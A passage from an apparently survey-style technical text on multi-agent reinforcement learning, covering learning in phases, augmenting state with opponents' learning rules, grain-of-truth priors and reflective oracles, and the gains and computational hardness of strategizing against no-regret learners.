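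Arslan and Yüksel prove that this method works in weakly acyclic games. In these games, agents starting from any deterministic stationary policies can reach a deterministic equilibrium by switching, one at a time, to best responses that improve on their current policies. If the phases are long enough and random actions are rare enough, the agents' policies form an equilibrium with probability as close to 1 as desired from some phase onward. Weakly acyclic games include games with shared rewards and Markov potential games with finitely many states. They don't include the keep-or-send game from Zinkevich and colleagues, which has no deterministic stationary equilibrium. In that game, agents could learn their action values perfectly in every phase and still never settle on fixed deterministic policies.

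The original method also requires agents to agree on when phases begin and end. Yongacoglu and colleagues remove this requirement by keeping the learning rate constant. With a rate of $1/n$, an estimate is the plain average of all observations. If an action has given a reward of 0 for 1,000 observations and a change in another agent's behavior raises the reward to 1, the average takes 1,000 more observations to reach one half. With a constant rate of 0.1, the estimate passes one half after seven. A constant rate leaves some random error in the estimates, but the method still reaches equilibrium with high probability in weakly acyclic games if the parameters are suitable and the phases are long enough.

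Some agents can't assume that the other agents' policies will stay fixed. *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (2026) treats play against an arbitrary opponent as a sequence of changing MDPs and restarts the learning algorithm when the environment seems to have changed. This works well when the opponent rarely switches policies, because the environment is then nearly stationary between switches. The survey by Hernandez-Leal and colleagues sorts algorithms by how they cope with changing opponents. In its terms, an agent that restarts "forgets" old data, whereas an independent Q-learner "ignores" the change.

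Phases restore the single-agent result only within each phase, because an agent's behaviour in one phase can still affect the policies it meets in the next. Suppose an opponent in the prisoner's dilemma cooperates throughout the first phase, and afterwards cooperates throughout a phase only if the agent cooperated at every step of the previous one. Defecting is best within each phase, but across phases the agent has the same problem as against tit-for-tat, with a discount factor of $\gamma^L$ for phases of $L$ steps. With $\gamma = 0.9$, always cooperating is best if phases last up to three steps, and alternating between phases of defection and cooperation is best for four to thirteen. From fourteen steps on, $\gamma^L$ is below 1/4 and always defecting is best, so the agent loses nothing by treating each phase as a separate problem. With $\gamma = 0.99$, phases would have to last at least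 138 steps for this to hold.

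## Can the result be restored by treating the other learners as part of the state?

If the other agents' learning rules are fixed, the result can be restored by adding their memories or policy parameters to the environment's state. The agent then faces an MDP again, with an optimal stationary policy. The new state may be huge, and the agent usually can't see all of it. If the other agents are also modelling the agent, the state would have to contain a model of itself, and so far only idealised constructions avoid this circularity.

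### Keeping the opponent's count

In the earlier game of matching pennies, the agent earns 1 whenever its coin differs from the opponent's, and the opponent chooses by counting the agent's past actions. Let the state $d$ be the number of Tails the agent has shown minus the number of Heads. The opponent shows Tails if $d > 0$ and Heads otherwise, so $d$ and the agent's action determine the reward. They also determine the next state, because $d$ rises by 1 when the agent shows Tails and falls by 1 when it shows Heads.

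The optimal rule is to show Tails when $d$ is zero or less, and Heads otherwise. With $\gamma = 0.9$, every state is then worth 10. The rule's action earns $1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 10$, and the other earns $0 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9$, so the rule satisfies Bellman's equation. The rule is stationary in $d$, although no stationary policy on the game's original single state earns more than 5.03.

The sign of $d$ determines what the opponent shows now, but it isn't enough for the state. If $d = 1$, one Heads changes what the opponent shows next, whereas if $d = 5$, it takes five. The state has to include whatever determines the opponent's future behaviour, not just its current policy. The state can still have far fewer possible values than the history. After 100 rounds there are 101 possible surpluses, but about $10^{30}$ possible sequences of the agent's actions.

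### The general construction

Let $z$ stand for everything inside the other agents that affects their future behaviour. For a Q-learner this might be its table of estimates, and for a neural network its weights, any running averages its training algorithm keeps, and any stored experience it will learn from later. Let $U(z' \mid z,s,a,s')$ be the probability that the learning rules change $z$ to $z'$ after everyone's actions $a$ take the environment from $s$ to $s'$. The augmented state is $x = (s,z)$, and it changes to $(s',z')$ with probability

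$$\tilde P(s',z' \mid s,z,a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s,z)\, P(s' \mid s,a_i,a_{-i})\, U(z' \mid z,s,a,s').$$

The history $h$ no longer appears in the formulas, because it affected the probabilities only through the other agents' policies, which $z$ now determines. The occupancy proof can therefore group histories that end in the same pair $(s,z)$, and Bellman's equation needs only one value per pair. If $z$ consists of real numbers, the state space is a continuum, but Blackwell's 1965 theorem still gives an optimal stationary policy when the agent has finitely many actions.

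As before, this requires the learning rules, and so $U$, to stay the same whatever policy the agent adopts.

Kim and colleagues use a related formalism, the Markov chain of joint policies mentioned earlier. All agents keep their policies fixed for $K$ episodes of $H$ steps and then update, so a smaller $K$ or $H$ makes the environment change faster. The agent in their problem chooses only its initial parameters, not a policy on the augmented state, and all its later updates follow a fixed gradient rule. This restriction makes the search easier, but it may lower the best achievable return and can't raise it.

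### A game whose moves are policies

Lu and co-authors (2022) treat a whole episode of play as one step of a larger "meta-game". Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, restate it as a single-agent decision problem:

| Part of the decision problem | In the meta-game |
|---|---|
| State | The policy parameters of all players, including the agent |
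| Action | The agent's policy parameters for the next episode |
| Transition rule | The other players' fixed learning rules |
| Reward | The agent's expected return over one episode |

Write $\phi^i_m$ for the agent's parameters in episode $m$ and $\phi^{-i}_m$ for the others'. The agent looks for a meta-policy, a rule from current parameters to its own next parameters, that maximises the expected value of

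$$\sum_{m=1}^{M} J^i(\phi^i_m,\phi^{-i}_m),$$

where $J^i$ is the agent's expected return in an episode. The other players are naive learners, which improve their policies as if everyone else's were fixed. Since the sum ends after $M$ episodes, the best meta-policy may also need to know how many remain. Influencing what the others learn is worth nothing in the last episode.

Reinforcement learners usually update from a batch of episodes. The 2024 paper therefore also describes a version in which the agent plays $B$ copies of the game in parallel, and the others update when all the copies finish an episode. The state must include the progress of all $B$ games as well as the others' parameters. One action in one game changes the update by order $1/B$, but the others then use their updated policies in every game. The agent can't observe the others' parameters in this version, so its policy uses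 a history covering many episodes.

### What the larger state costs

A small network with 1,000 weights, each stored in 16 bits, has $2^{16{,}000}$ possible settings, or about $10^{4816}$. Many of these settings behave identically, because reordering the units within a layer changes the list of weights but not the network's output. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* cites this redundancy, the number of weights, and their lack of readable structure as reasons why feeding one network's weights into another is impractical.

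The state may also need to include the round number. Suppose the opponent in matching pennies shows Tails with probability $f$, the fraction of Tails among the agent's past actions. The opponent can update $f$ after each round with a step size of $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of rounds so far. If $f$ is 1/2 after two rounds, another Tails raises it to 2/3. If $f$ is 1/2 after 1,000 rounds, another Tails raises it only to about 0.5005. So $f$ alone isn't a valid state, but the pair $(f,n)$ is, and the agent can forget the order of its past actions. No pair occurs twice in a run, so a "stationary" policy on these pairs may act differently at every step. If the opponent used a constant step size instead, $f$ alone would be enough.

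Finally, the agent may be unable to see $z$. In the original counting game it can work out $d$ from its own actions, but suppose the opponent has already counted some earlier rounds that the agent didn't see, and the surplus is now 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability. The agent's best plan begins with Heads, which is sure to win. The surplus is then 0, 1 or 2, and a second Heads loses with probability 1/3. If it wins, the surplus is 0 or 1, and the third round is a toss-up. By then the opponent's coins have revealed the surplus, and the agent wins every later round. With $\gamma = 0.9$, its expected return is

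$$10 - 0.9 \times \tfrac13 - 0.81 \times \tfrac23 \times \tfrac12 = 9.43,$$

compared with 10 if it could see the count. This is the partially observable case from earlier, so the optimal policy is stationary in the agent's belief about $d$. An agent that doesn't know the learning rule can include several candidate rules in its belief. But if the true rule isn't among them, its predictions may never become accurate.

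### When every agent models the others

If the opponent also keeps a model of the agent and uses it to plan, the agent's augmented state must include that model. That model includes a model of the agent's model of the opponent, and so on. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* lists this regress among the obstacles to inferring another agent's policy from its behaviour.

The regress has a solution if agents can read each other's programs. In Tennenholtz's "program equilibrium" (2004), each player submits a program that receives the other's source code as input. Two programs that simulated each other would never finish, but they can search for proofs instead. The program FairBot cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma exactly when it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Let $P$ be the statement that two FairBots cooperate with each other. If $P$ has a proof,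 both programs find it and cooperate, so $P$ is true. By Löb's theorem, if we can prove "if $P$ is provable, then $P$ is true", we can prove $P$ itself. So $P$ has a proof, and the two FairBots cooperate.

No general method can verify how an arbitrary program will behave, and a proof about one program's behavior can fail after a trivial change to its code. The paper suggests having a large language model read the code instead, though this doesn't give the guarantee a proof would.

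### The grain of truth

Agents that see only each other's actions have to learn by observation. A Bayesian agent starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each candidate description of its environment. It updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule and plays a best response to the resulting mixture of candidates. The environment includes the other agents, and a candidate may describe behaviour that depends on the whole history, so it can describe agents that are also learning.

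Kalai and Lehrer introduced the condition this approach needs in 1993. Let $\mu(h)$ be the true probability of a history $h$ given the policies everyone follows, and let $\xi(h)$ be the probability under the agent's prior, with its own policy the same. The agent's beliefs have a grain of truth if some constant $C > 0$ satisfies

$$\xi(h) \ge C\,\mu(h) \quad \text{for every finite history } h.$$

A prior that gives the true environment a positive weight $w$ meets this condition with $C = w$. A 1962 theorem by Blackwell and Dubins implies that the agent's predictions of the entire future then converge to the true probabilities, with probability 1. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) also cites a bound of $\log(1/w)$ on the total expected prediction error, measured by relative entropy. If the truth has a prior weight of 1/1,000, the expected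 error over all time is at most about 10 bits.

Kalai and Lehrer studied infinitely repeated games in which players see each other's actions and know their own payoffs. They proved that if all players' beliefs contain a grain of truth, play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's policy is a best response to the others'. These policies may depend on the whole history, so the result doesn't give the players a stationary equilibrium on the game's own state.

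The counting opponent shows how hard the condition is to meet. It behaves exactly like a Bayesian learner that models the agent as tossing a coin of unknown fixed bias, with every bias equally likely. The agent's best response is to alternate, starting with Tails. The opponent's prior gives the first ten of these actions a probability of 1/2,772, and the first twenty about one in 3.9 million. Their true probability is 1, so no constant $C$ satisfies the condition, and the opponent loses every round.

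We could add the agent's alternating rule to the opponent's candidates. The opponent would then learn to predict it and start matching the agent's coins, so alternating would no longer be the agent's best response. The agent's new best response might also be missing from the opponent's candidates, and adding it would change the opponent's behaviour again. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues explain that the solution has to be a fixed point, meaning a set of candidates that already contains the best responses of agents whose priors cover that set.

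In matching pennies, two deterministic players can't both have a grain of truth. If they did, their play would eventually be close to a Nash equilibrium. Each would then win nearly every round, because a best response to a deterministic rule always wins, but only one player can win a round. So for both to have a grain of truth, at least one has to randomise, and as in the keep-or-send game, its own payoffs don't determine the probabilities.

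More generally, Nachbar (1997, 2005) showed that in many repeated games, if players can learn to predict a sufficiently varied set of strategies, some player's best response is one that the opponent cannot learn to predict. Foster and Young (2001) proved that in some games, perfectly rational players who are uncertain about each other's payoffs cannot learn to predict one another, whatever learning rule they use.

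### Oracles that can toss a coin

AIXI, an idealised agent devised by Marcus Hutter, has a prior that covers every computable environment and favours simple ones. But AIXI itself isn't computable, so its prior doesn't cover an environment containing another AIXI. When two AIXIs interact, their priors may therefore lack a grain of truth.

A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that removes this gap. Given a program and a number $p$, it answers whether the program outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$, even if the program itself queries the oracle. When the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer at random. This lets it handle a program that queries the oracle about itself with $p = 1/2$, then outputs 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". Either fixed answer would be wrong, but if the oracle tosses a fair coin, the program outputs 1 with probability 1/2, and the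 random answer is consistent. Fallenstein and co-authors proved in 2015 that an oracle can be consistent in this way for all programs at once.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) uses such an oracle to define a set of candidate environments that contains every computable one. An agent that is Bayes-optimal for this set can itself be run as a program with access to the oracle. Environments that contain other such agents therefore belong to the set, and each agent has a grain of truth. When the environment is unknown, Bayes-optimal agents may still explore too little to reach an equilibrium. Agents can instead use Thompson sampling, in which they draw an environment at random according to their current beliefs and act optimally for it. The paper proves that if all agents do this, they converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium.

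*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends the construction to more general sets of actions and observations. It also constructs an agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy. "Limit-computable" means that a computer can produce a series of estimates that converges to the right answer, though there may be no way to tell how close any given estimate is.

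### Agents that predict their own actions

*Embedded Agency* (2019) surveys problems for agents that are part of the world they reason about, including that an agent's model of the world has to fit inside that world. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues apply this view to learning among several agents. Their embedded Bayesian agents have a prior over "universes", each describing both the agent's own policy and its environment. The agent updates its beliefs after both its own actions and its observations, so its action can be evidence about the other agents.

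They illustrate this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each player cares only about the current round. Mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual defection gives each 1, while a lone defector gets 3 and the cooperator 0. An agent begins with probability $\alpha$ that the other player is an exact copy of itself. Otherwise, it thinks the other's policy is an independent draw from the same distribution as its own. Let $m_k$ be the probability that a policy drawn from that distribution defects throughout $k$ rounds of mutual defection. After those rounds, the "copy" hypothesis has weight $\alpha m_k$, since one policy had to defect, and the "independent" hypothesis has weight $(1-\alpha)m_k^2$, since two did. The probability of a copy is therefore

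$$c_k = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,m_k}.$$

Cooperating earns 1 more than defecting if the other player is a copy, because the copy does the same, and 1 less if the other player is independent. So the agent cooperates once $c_k$ exceeds 1/2. The table's example uses $\alpha = 0.2$ and $m_k = 0.1 + 0.9/2^k$.

| Rounds of mutual defection so far | $m_k$ | Probability of a copy | Next action |
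|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.20 | defect |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.31 | defect |
| 2 | 0.325 | 0.43 | defect |
| 3 | 0.2125 | 0.54 | cooperate |

Two such agents with the same prior cooperate from the fourth round on. With these values of $m_k$, they would defect forever if $\alpha$ were 1/11 or less. Meulemans and colleagues defend a large $\alpha$ by arguing that a universe with two identical agents has a shorter description than one with two different agents. They prove that a prior based on description length always links an agent's policy to its environment to some degree.

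This reasoning follows evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news about the world. Causal decision theory counts only what an action brings about, so it recommends defecting even when the agent is certain that its opponent is a copy of itself. In a forum discussion of *embedded universal predictive intelligence*, a commenter describes the proposal as "just" a mathematically rigorous version of evidential decision theory for embedded agents. Readers who reject evidential reasoning have little reason to accept the cooperative result, but the prediction results don't depend on that reasoning.

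### What these agents converge to

Nash equilibrium doesn't fit agents that treat their own actions as evidence, so Meulemans and colleagues define two new equilibrium concepts, based partly on Kalai and Lehrer's "subjective" equilibrium. The table compares them in repeated games where players see each other's actions.

| Equilibrium | How an agent judges a deviation | Can copies cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma? |
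|---|---|---|
| Nash | The others' actual policies stay the same | No |
| Subjective Nash | By its own beliefs, which must be right about what actually happens | No |
| Subjective embedded | As above, but the deviation may be evidence about the others | Yes |
| Embedded | By a shared distribution over how the agents' policies may be related | Yes, if it links their choices closely enough |

Meulemans and colleagues consider an infinitely repeated game in which each agent has a prior over the whole universe, including its own policy. Each prior has a grain of truth and gives every possible history a positive probability. They prove that agents that best-respond to these beliefs converge to an approximate subjective embedded equilibrium. If the agents all have the same prior, their behaviour also approaches an approximate embedded equilibrium. If each agent's beliefs about its own policy and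 its environment are independent, play approaches a Nash equilibrium, as in the classical result.

The guarantee is much weaker in general environments, where agents may have private observations and have to learn what their rewards are. Agents still converge to a version of subjective equilibrium that allows for private information. But for every set of deterministic policies, however bad, some beliefs make those policies a subjective equilibrium. For example, an agent that wrongly believes any change in its behaviour would be disastrous never tries one, so it never discovers its mistake. To make good decisions, an agent therefore needs to know what would happen if it acted differently, as well as what will happen under its own policy.

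To show that a grain of truth is possible for such agents, Meulemans and colleagues give two constructions. One extends reflective oracles to universes. The other, the "reflective universal inductor", is a predictor that averages over programs that can query the predictor itself. They prove that a consistent predictor of this kind exists. The inductor stays closer to standard Bayesian prediction than the oracle construction does, because a reflective oracle must assign arbitrary outputs to programs that never finish. However, all agents that use the inductor must have the same prior and can make only a limited number of queries per action. They therefore plan a finite number of steps ahead, and the proof that they converge requires this number to grow without limit. With a fixed number of steps, an agent can fail to converge to a best response even if it has a grain of truth. This disproves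 a conjecture by Catt and co-authors (2023) about a similar agent that plans one step ahead.

None of these agents can run on a real computer. Meulemans and colleagues expect practical approximations to lack a grain of truth, and they leave open how quickly performance would suffer as a result. Both constructions also require all the agents to use the same oracle, whose answers come from a fixed point computed in advance. The agents' models of one another are therefore consistent from the start, which would not be guaranteed if the agents were developed separately.

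## How much can an agent gain by planning around another's learning, and how hard is the plan to find?

Against a single no-regret learner, an agent can earn about as much per round as it could by publicly committing to a mixed action. In some games it can earn far more by changing its behaviour over time. The best plan is easy to approximate when the players' interests are opposed, but in general no fast method can find even a nearly optimal one unless P = NP. An agent that doesn't know how its opponent responds may also need exponentially many attempts to find out.

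Most of this work uses undiscounted rewards over $T$ rounds and examines which gains grow in proportion to $T$. A discounting agent would put less value on plans that give up early reward to earn more later.

### What a fixed mixture secures

In each cell of the table, the agent's payoff comes first and the learner's second.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

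Up earns the agent 1 more than Down whatever the learner does, so an agent that best-responds to the learner's current behaviour always plays Up. The learner then learns to play Left, and the agent gets 1 per round.

Suppose the agent instead plays Up with probability 0.49 in every round. The learner then earns an average of 0.51 from playing Right and 0.49 from playing Left. If the learner plays Right, the agent earns 0.49 × 3 + 0.51 × 2 = 2.49 on average. As the probability of Up rises towards 1/2, the agent's average payoff approaches 2.5. This is the game's Stackelberg value, the most the agent could get by publicly committing to a mixed action if the learner then best responds to it.

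The agent doesn't have to announce anything. If the agent plays $a_t$ and the learner plays $b_t$ in round $t$, the learner's regret is

$$\max_b \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_L(a_t,b) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_L(a_t,b_t),$$

where $u_L$ is the learner's payoff. For a no-regret learner this grows more slowly than $T$. Against the 0.49 mixture, each round of Left adds 0.02 to the learner's expected regret. If that regret is at most 1,000 after a million rounds, the learner plays Left in at most 50,000 of them on average. Each of those rounds costs the agent 2, so it still earns at least 2.39 per round.

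Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, study two-player games in which no learner action is weakly dominated, meaning that no mixture of the learner's other actions always does at least as well. They prove that in every such game, for any $\varepsilon > 0$, the agent can play some fixed mixture and earn at least $(V-\varepsilon)T$ over $T$ rounds, minus an amount that grows more slowly than $T$, where $V$ is the Stackelberg value. The agent gives up $\varepsilon$ to make the intended action strictly best for the learner, who might otherwise break a tie in favor of a different action.

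This policy is stationary, but it is not a best response to the learner's current play. When the learner plays Right, the agent could earn 3 by playing Up. The agent plays Down about half the time only because of what the learner would otherwise learn.

### Earning more by changing course

Many no-regret learners are "mean-based", meaning they rarely play an action that would have earned much less in total than another against the agent's past actions. If an action's total is more than $\varepsilon T$ behind another's, the learner plays the worse action with probability at most $\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero as $T$ grows.

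The standard example is multiplicative weights (also called Hedge), which plays each action with probability proportional to $e^{\eta R}$, where $R$ is the action's total payoff so far and $\eta$ is a step size. With $\eta = 0.001$ and a million rounds, an action whose total is 10,000 behind the best action's has a probability below 0.00005.

Deng and colleagues construct a game in which an agent can exploit this dependence on past totals. One of their payoffs shrinks as $T$ grows, and the version below fixes it at 0.1.

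| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is 0. The agent can get a positive payoff only when the learner plays Right and the agent plays Bottom more than half the time. But then the learner does better with Mid than with Right, so it plays Mid and the agent gets −2.

If the agent plays Top for the first half of the game and Bottom for the second, then apart from short transitions, a mean-based learner responds as follows.

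| Share of rounds | Agent | Learner | Agent's payoff per round | Learner's payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 50% | Top | Left | 0 | 0.1 |
| Next 5% | Bottom | Left | 0 | −1 |
| Last 45% | Bottom | Right | 2 | 0 |

During the first half, Left's total rises to $0.05T$ and Mid's falls to $-0.5T$, while Right's stays at zero. When the agent switches to Bottom, Left loses its lead after $0.05T$ rounds. Mid is now the learner's best reply to Bottom, but its total takes the whole second half to climb back to zero, so the learner plays Right until the end. The agent earns about $0.9T$. Against multiplicative weights with $\eta = 0.001$ and a million rounds, the agent loses some of this during the transitions and earns about 883,000.

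The learner meets its own standard, because its payoffs add up to about zero, as they would if it had played Mid or Right throughout. In the original version, the agent's total approaches $T$, because Left's payoff shrinks and the learner stops playing it sooner.

Deng and colleagues generalised a 2018 result by Braverman and co-authors, who showed that a seller facing a mean-based buyer in repeated auctions can earn more than the best revenue from a single auction.

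### How a learner can protect itself

We can see the learner's mistake by looking separately at the rounds in which it played Right. The agent always played Bottom in those rounds, so Mid would have earned the learner 1 more each time. Ordinary regret doesn't capture this mistake because it compares the learner's total payoff only with what it would have earned by playing Mid in every round, including the first half.

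Swap regret allows the finer comparison. It is the most the learner could have gained by replacing each action with a fixed substitute wherever it occurred:

$$\max_{f} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[ u_L(a_t,f(b_t)) - u_L(a_t,b_t) \big],$$

where $f$ assigns a substitute to each action. In the example, replacing Right with Mid and keeping the rest gives a swap regret of about $0.45T$.

If the learner's swap regret grows more slowly than $T$, the agent can't earn more than about $V$ per round. Suppose we group the rounds by the learner's action $b$, and let $\alpha_b$ be the mixture of actions the agent played in that group. The learner would gain little by replacing $b$ with another action throughout the group, so $b$ is nearly a best response to $\alpha_b$. The agent's average payoff in the group is therefore at most about $V$, by the definition of the Stackelberg value. This holds for every action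 the learner plays often, and the rounds with other actions are too few to change the agent's overall average much.

A learner with only two actions gets this protection automatically. Replacing its first action with the second means always playing the second, and ordinary regret already measures the gain from doing that. The same is true of replacing the second with the first. Exchanging the two actions gains exactly the sum of what these two replacements gain. The exploit therefore needs a learner with at least three actions. In the Up-and-Down game, an agent could play Down for the first half and Up for the second. The learner would play Right almost throughout, and the agent would earn 2 per round in the first half and 3 in the second, for an average of 2.5, the Stackelberg value.

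*Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (Mansour, Mohri and colleagues, 2022) proves that low swap regret is also necessary to keep an agent from earning much more than $VT$. If a learning algorithm has swap regret $R$ on some sequence of payoffs, there is a game in which an agent earns $R/2$ more than $VT$ against it. For $N$ actions, a known algorithm keeps swap regret to order $\sqrt{TN\log N}$, compared with $\sqrt{T \log N}$ for ordinary regret.

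A learner with private information, such as a buyer whose valuation of the item changes from auction to auction, is harder to protect. Mansour and colleagues show with an example that running a separate low-swap-regret algorithm for each valuation isn't enough. They define a stronger kind of regret and show that keeping it low does cap the agent's earnings, but the running time of their algorithm for doing this grows exponentially with the number of valuations.

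### Two learners at once

Even the basic guarantee can fail against two learners. *Playing Against No-Regret Players* (D'Andrea, 2022) gives an example in which one learner chooses T or B and the other chooses L or R. Each learner gets 1 for (T, L) or (B, R) and 0 otherwise. The agent has only one action, and it gets 1 for (T, R), −1 for (B, L) and 0 for the other pairs.

With several learners, the Stackelberg value is computed by assuming that they respond with a Nash equilibrium of the game among themselves. In this example, every such equilibrium gives the agent 0 on average. The two learners may instead cycle through (T, L), (B, R) and (B, L). Each then gets 1 in two rounds out of three. No fixed action would have earned either of them more against the other's play, so neither has any regret. The agent averages −1/3 per round during this cycle.

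The cycle is a correlated equilibrium, in which the players' actions can depend on one another as if a referee had coordinated them. D'Andrea therefore replaces the Stackelberg value with a lower one, calculated by assuming that the learners settle on the correlated equilibrium that is worst for the agent. This value is −1/3 in the example. The agent can guarantee itself nearly this value by playing a fixed mixture of actions if the learners have no internal regret, a condition close to having no swap regret.

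### Searching for the best plan

Suppose the agent knows the learner's rule and both players' payoffs. With a rule such as multiplicative weights, the running total payoff for each of the learner's actions determines what the learner does next, so these totals and the round number can serve as the augmented state.

Deng and colleagues describe the problem as steering a point whose coordinates are the learner's totals. Each of the agent's actions moves the point in a fixed direction. The space divides into regions according to which total is highest, and the agent's payoff depends on its own action and the current region. Only differences between totals matter, so a learner with $N$ actions needs $N-1$ coordinates. Within a region, the agent can replace any series of moves with their average and earn the same, so each visit to a region can be a single stage with one mixture of actions. Deng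 and colleagues conjecture that the best plan either has at most $N$ stages or repeats a cycle of at most $N$ stages, perhaps with the stages growing longer each time.

For a small game, backward induction finds the best sequence of unmixed actions. The totals depend only on how often the agent has played each action, so with two actions and 1,000 rounds, backward induction has to check about 500,000 combinations of round and counts. With 20 actions, about $10^{40}$ sets of counts are possible after 1,000 rounds, far too many to go through.

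Researchers have proved that no fast algorithm can find the best plan in every game unless P = NP. Most computer scientists doubt that P = NP, which would mean that a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check.

The first such result concerned fictitious play, the rule that the counting opponent followed in matching pennies. Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis (2024), in *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners*, turn a graph into a repeated game. The agent can earn $T$ if the graph has a route that visits every vertex once and returns to its start, and at most $T-1$ otherwise. Deciding whether such a route exists is a classic hard problem, so finding the agent's best sequence of actions is hard too. The two cases differ by only one unit of reward, so the proof doesn't rule out a fast method that gets within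 a small fraction of the optimum. It also doesn't cover no-regret algorithms, since fictitious play isn't one.

*Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman, 2025) removes both limitations. The learner uses multiplicative weights, and the proof starts from a version of the travelling salesman problem in which every distance is 1 or 2. Even finding a tour within about 0.2% of the shortest is hard. The proof builds a game that preserves this gap, so for some constant $c > 0$ no polynomial-time method can always find a sequence of actions that earns within $cT$ of the best one. This holds even for very slow learners, with step sizes as small as $1/T^{0.99}$. At a step size of zero the problem becomes easy, because the learner never changes.

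### Activate, then harvest

These proofs left open whether mixed actions could make the plan easier to find. A mixed action lets the agent push the learner's totals in several directions at once, and in one-shot commitment problems it makes the best choice easy to compute. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) proves that even if the agent may mix in every round, no polynomial-time method can always come within $cT$ of the best sequence of unmixed actions. The proof also covers every deterministic mean-based learner that drops an action once its total has fallen behind by $T$ raised to some power sufficiently below 1.

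The construction starts from the problem of finding a large independent set in a graph, meaning a set of vertices with no edge between any two. For each vertex $v$, the agent has an "activate" action and a "harvest" action, and the learner has a "reward" action. The agent earns 1 when it harvests $v$ while the learner plays the reward action for $v$, and nothing otherwise. The learner also has a neutral action, whose total is always zero, and "alarm" actions for every vertex and every edge.

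The agent begins with a setup phase of $Nk$ rounds, where $N$ is the number of vertices and $k$ sets the scale. It then activates $v$ for $1.5k$ rounds and harvests it for $0.5k$ rounds. The learner's totals change as follows.

| Learner's action | After setup | After activating $v$ | After harvesting $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward action for $v$ | $-k$ | $0.5k$ | 0 |
| Alarm for $v$ | $-1.5k$ | 0 | 0 |
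| Alarm for an edge from $v$ to an unused vertex | $-1.5k$ | 0 | 0 |
| Alarm for an edge from $v$ to a vertex already used | not applicable | $1.5k$ | $1.5k$ |

Activating $v$ puts its reward action in the lead, and the agent then earns about $0.5k$ by harvesting before the lead is gone. But if the agent has already used a neighbour of $v$, the alarm for the edge between them is far ahead, so the learner plays that alarm and the agent earns nothing. The vertex's own alarm stops the agent from using $v$ again, because activating $v$ a second time would raise this alarm as much as the reward action.

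The agent can therefore use this schedule on any independent set and earn about $0.5k$ per vertex. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis also prove the converse, up to a constant factor. A simple procedure can extract a large independent set from any plan that earns a lot, however the plan mixes and interleaves its actions. It is hard even to distinguish graphs with large independent sets from graphs with only much smaller ones, so finding a nearly optimal plan is also hard.

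These results all concern the worst case, and they rely on artificial games whose number of actions grows with $T$. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis leave open how much random noise can be added to the payoffs before the construction fails. Many natural problems are easier, and Assos and colleagues list efficient methods for certain auctions and contracts, for games in which each player has two actions, and for learners with a short memory.

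### Opposed interests

In a zero-sum game, the agent can do nearly as well as possible without planning. Let $v$ be the value of the one-shot game to the agent. In each round, the agent computes the learner's current mixture and plays a best response to it, which earns at least $v$. Over $T$ rounds, no plan can earn more than $vT$ plus the learner's regret, because the learner's best fixed reply to the agent's average behaviour would hold the agent to at most $vT$. So best responding each round falls short of the best plan by at most the learner's regret, as Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis point out.

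The remaining gain above $vT$ comes from two sources. First, a learner with $m$ actions takes time to drop its bad ones, and Assos and colleagues show that in continuous time this adds at most $\ln(m)/\eta$ to the agent's payoff. The best plan in continuous time is a constant mixture, which a computer can find in polynomial time. Second, when play proceeds in separate rounds, the learner also reacts with a delay, which adds at most another $\eta T/2$ if payoffs are between −1 and 1.

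In matching pennies with payoffs of 1 and −1, an agent can exploit the delay by alternating Heads and Tails. After each Heads, the learner slightly favors the reply to Heads, so the agent earns $\tanh(\eta)$, or roughly $\eta$, by playing Tails in the next round. With $\eta = 0.001$, the agent gains 500 over a million rounds. For any zero-sum game with three learner actions and payoffs between −1 and 1, the two bounds limit the total gain to about 1,600. In the Top-and-Bottom game, where the players' interests are not opposed, the gain from the same learner was about 883,000.

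### Two meanings of regret

So far the agent has known the learner's rule. If it doesn't, it has to find out during play how the learner responds, and a natural aim is to keep its own regret low. Ordinary regret, also called external regret, assumes the learner would have played the same way whatever the agent did. Policy regret accounts for how the learner would have reacted if the agent had used a different policy from the start.

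Write $V(\pi,g)$ for the agent's expected reward in one episode when it follows $\pi$ and the opponent follows $g$. Let $\pi_t$ and $g_t$ be the policies they actually used in episode $t$, and let $g_t^{\pi}$ be the opponent's policy if the agent had used $\pi$ throughout. Then

$$\text{external regret} = \max_\pi \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[V(\pi,g_t) - V(\pi_t,g_t)\big], \qquad \text{policy regret} = \max_\pi \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[V(\pi,g_t^{\pi}) - V(\pi_t,g_t)\big].$$

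The two can lead to opposite behaviour. An agent that plays 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat, with the payoffs used earlier, gets the following results.

| Agent's policy | Total reward | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 104 | 0 | 196 |
| Always cooperate | 300 | 200 | 0 |

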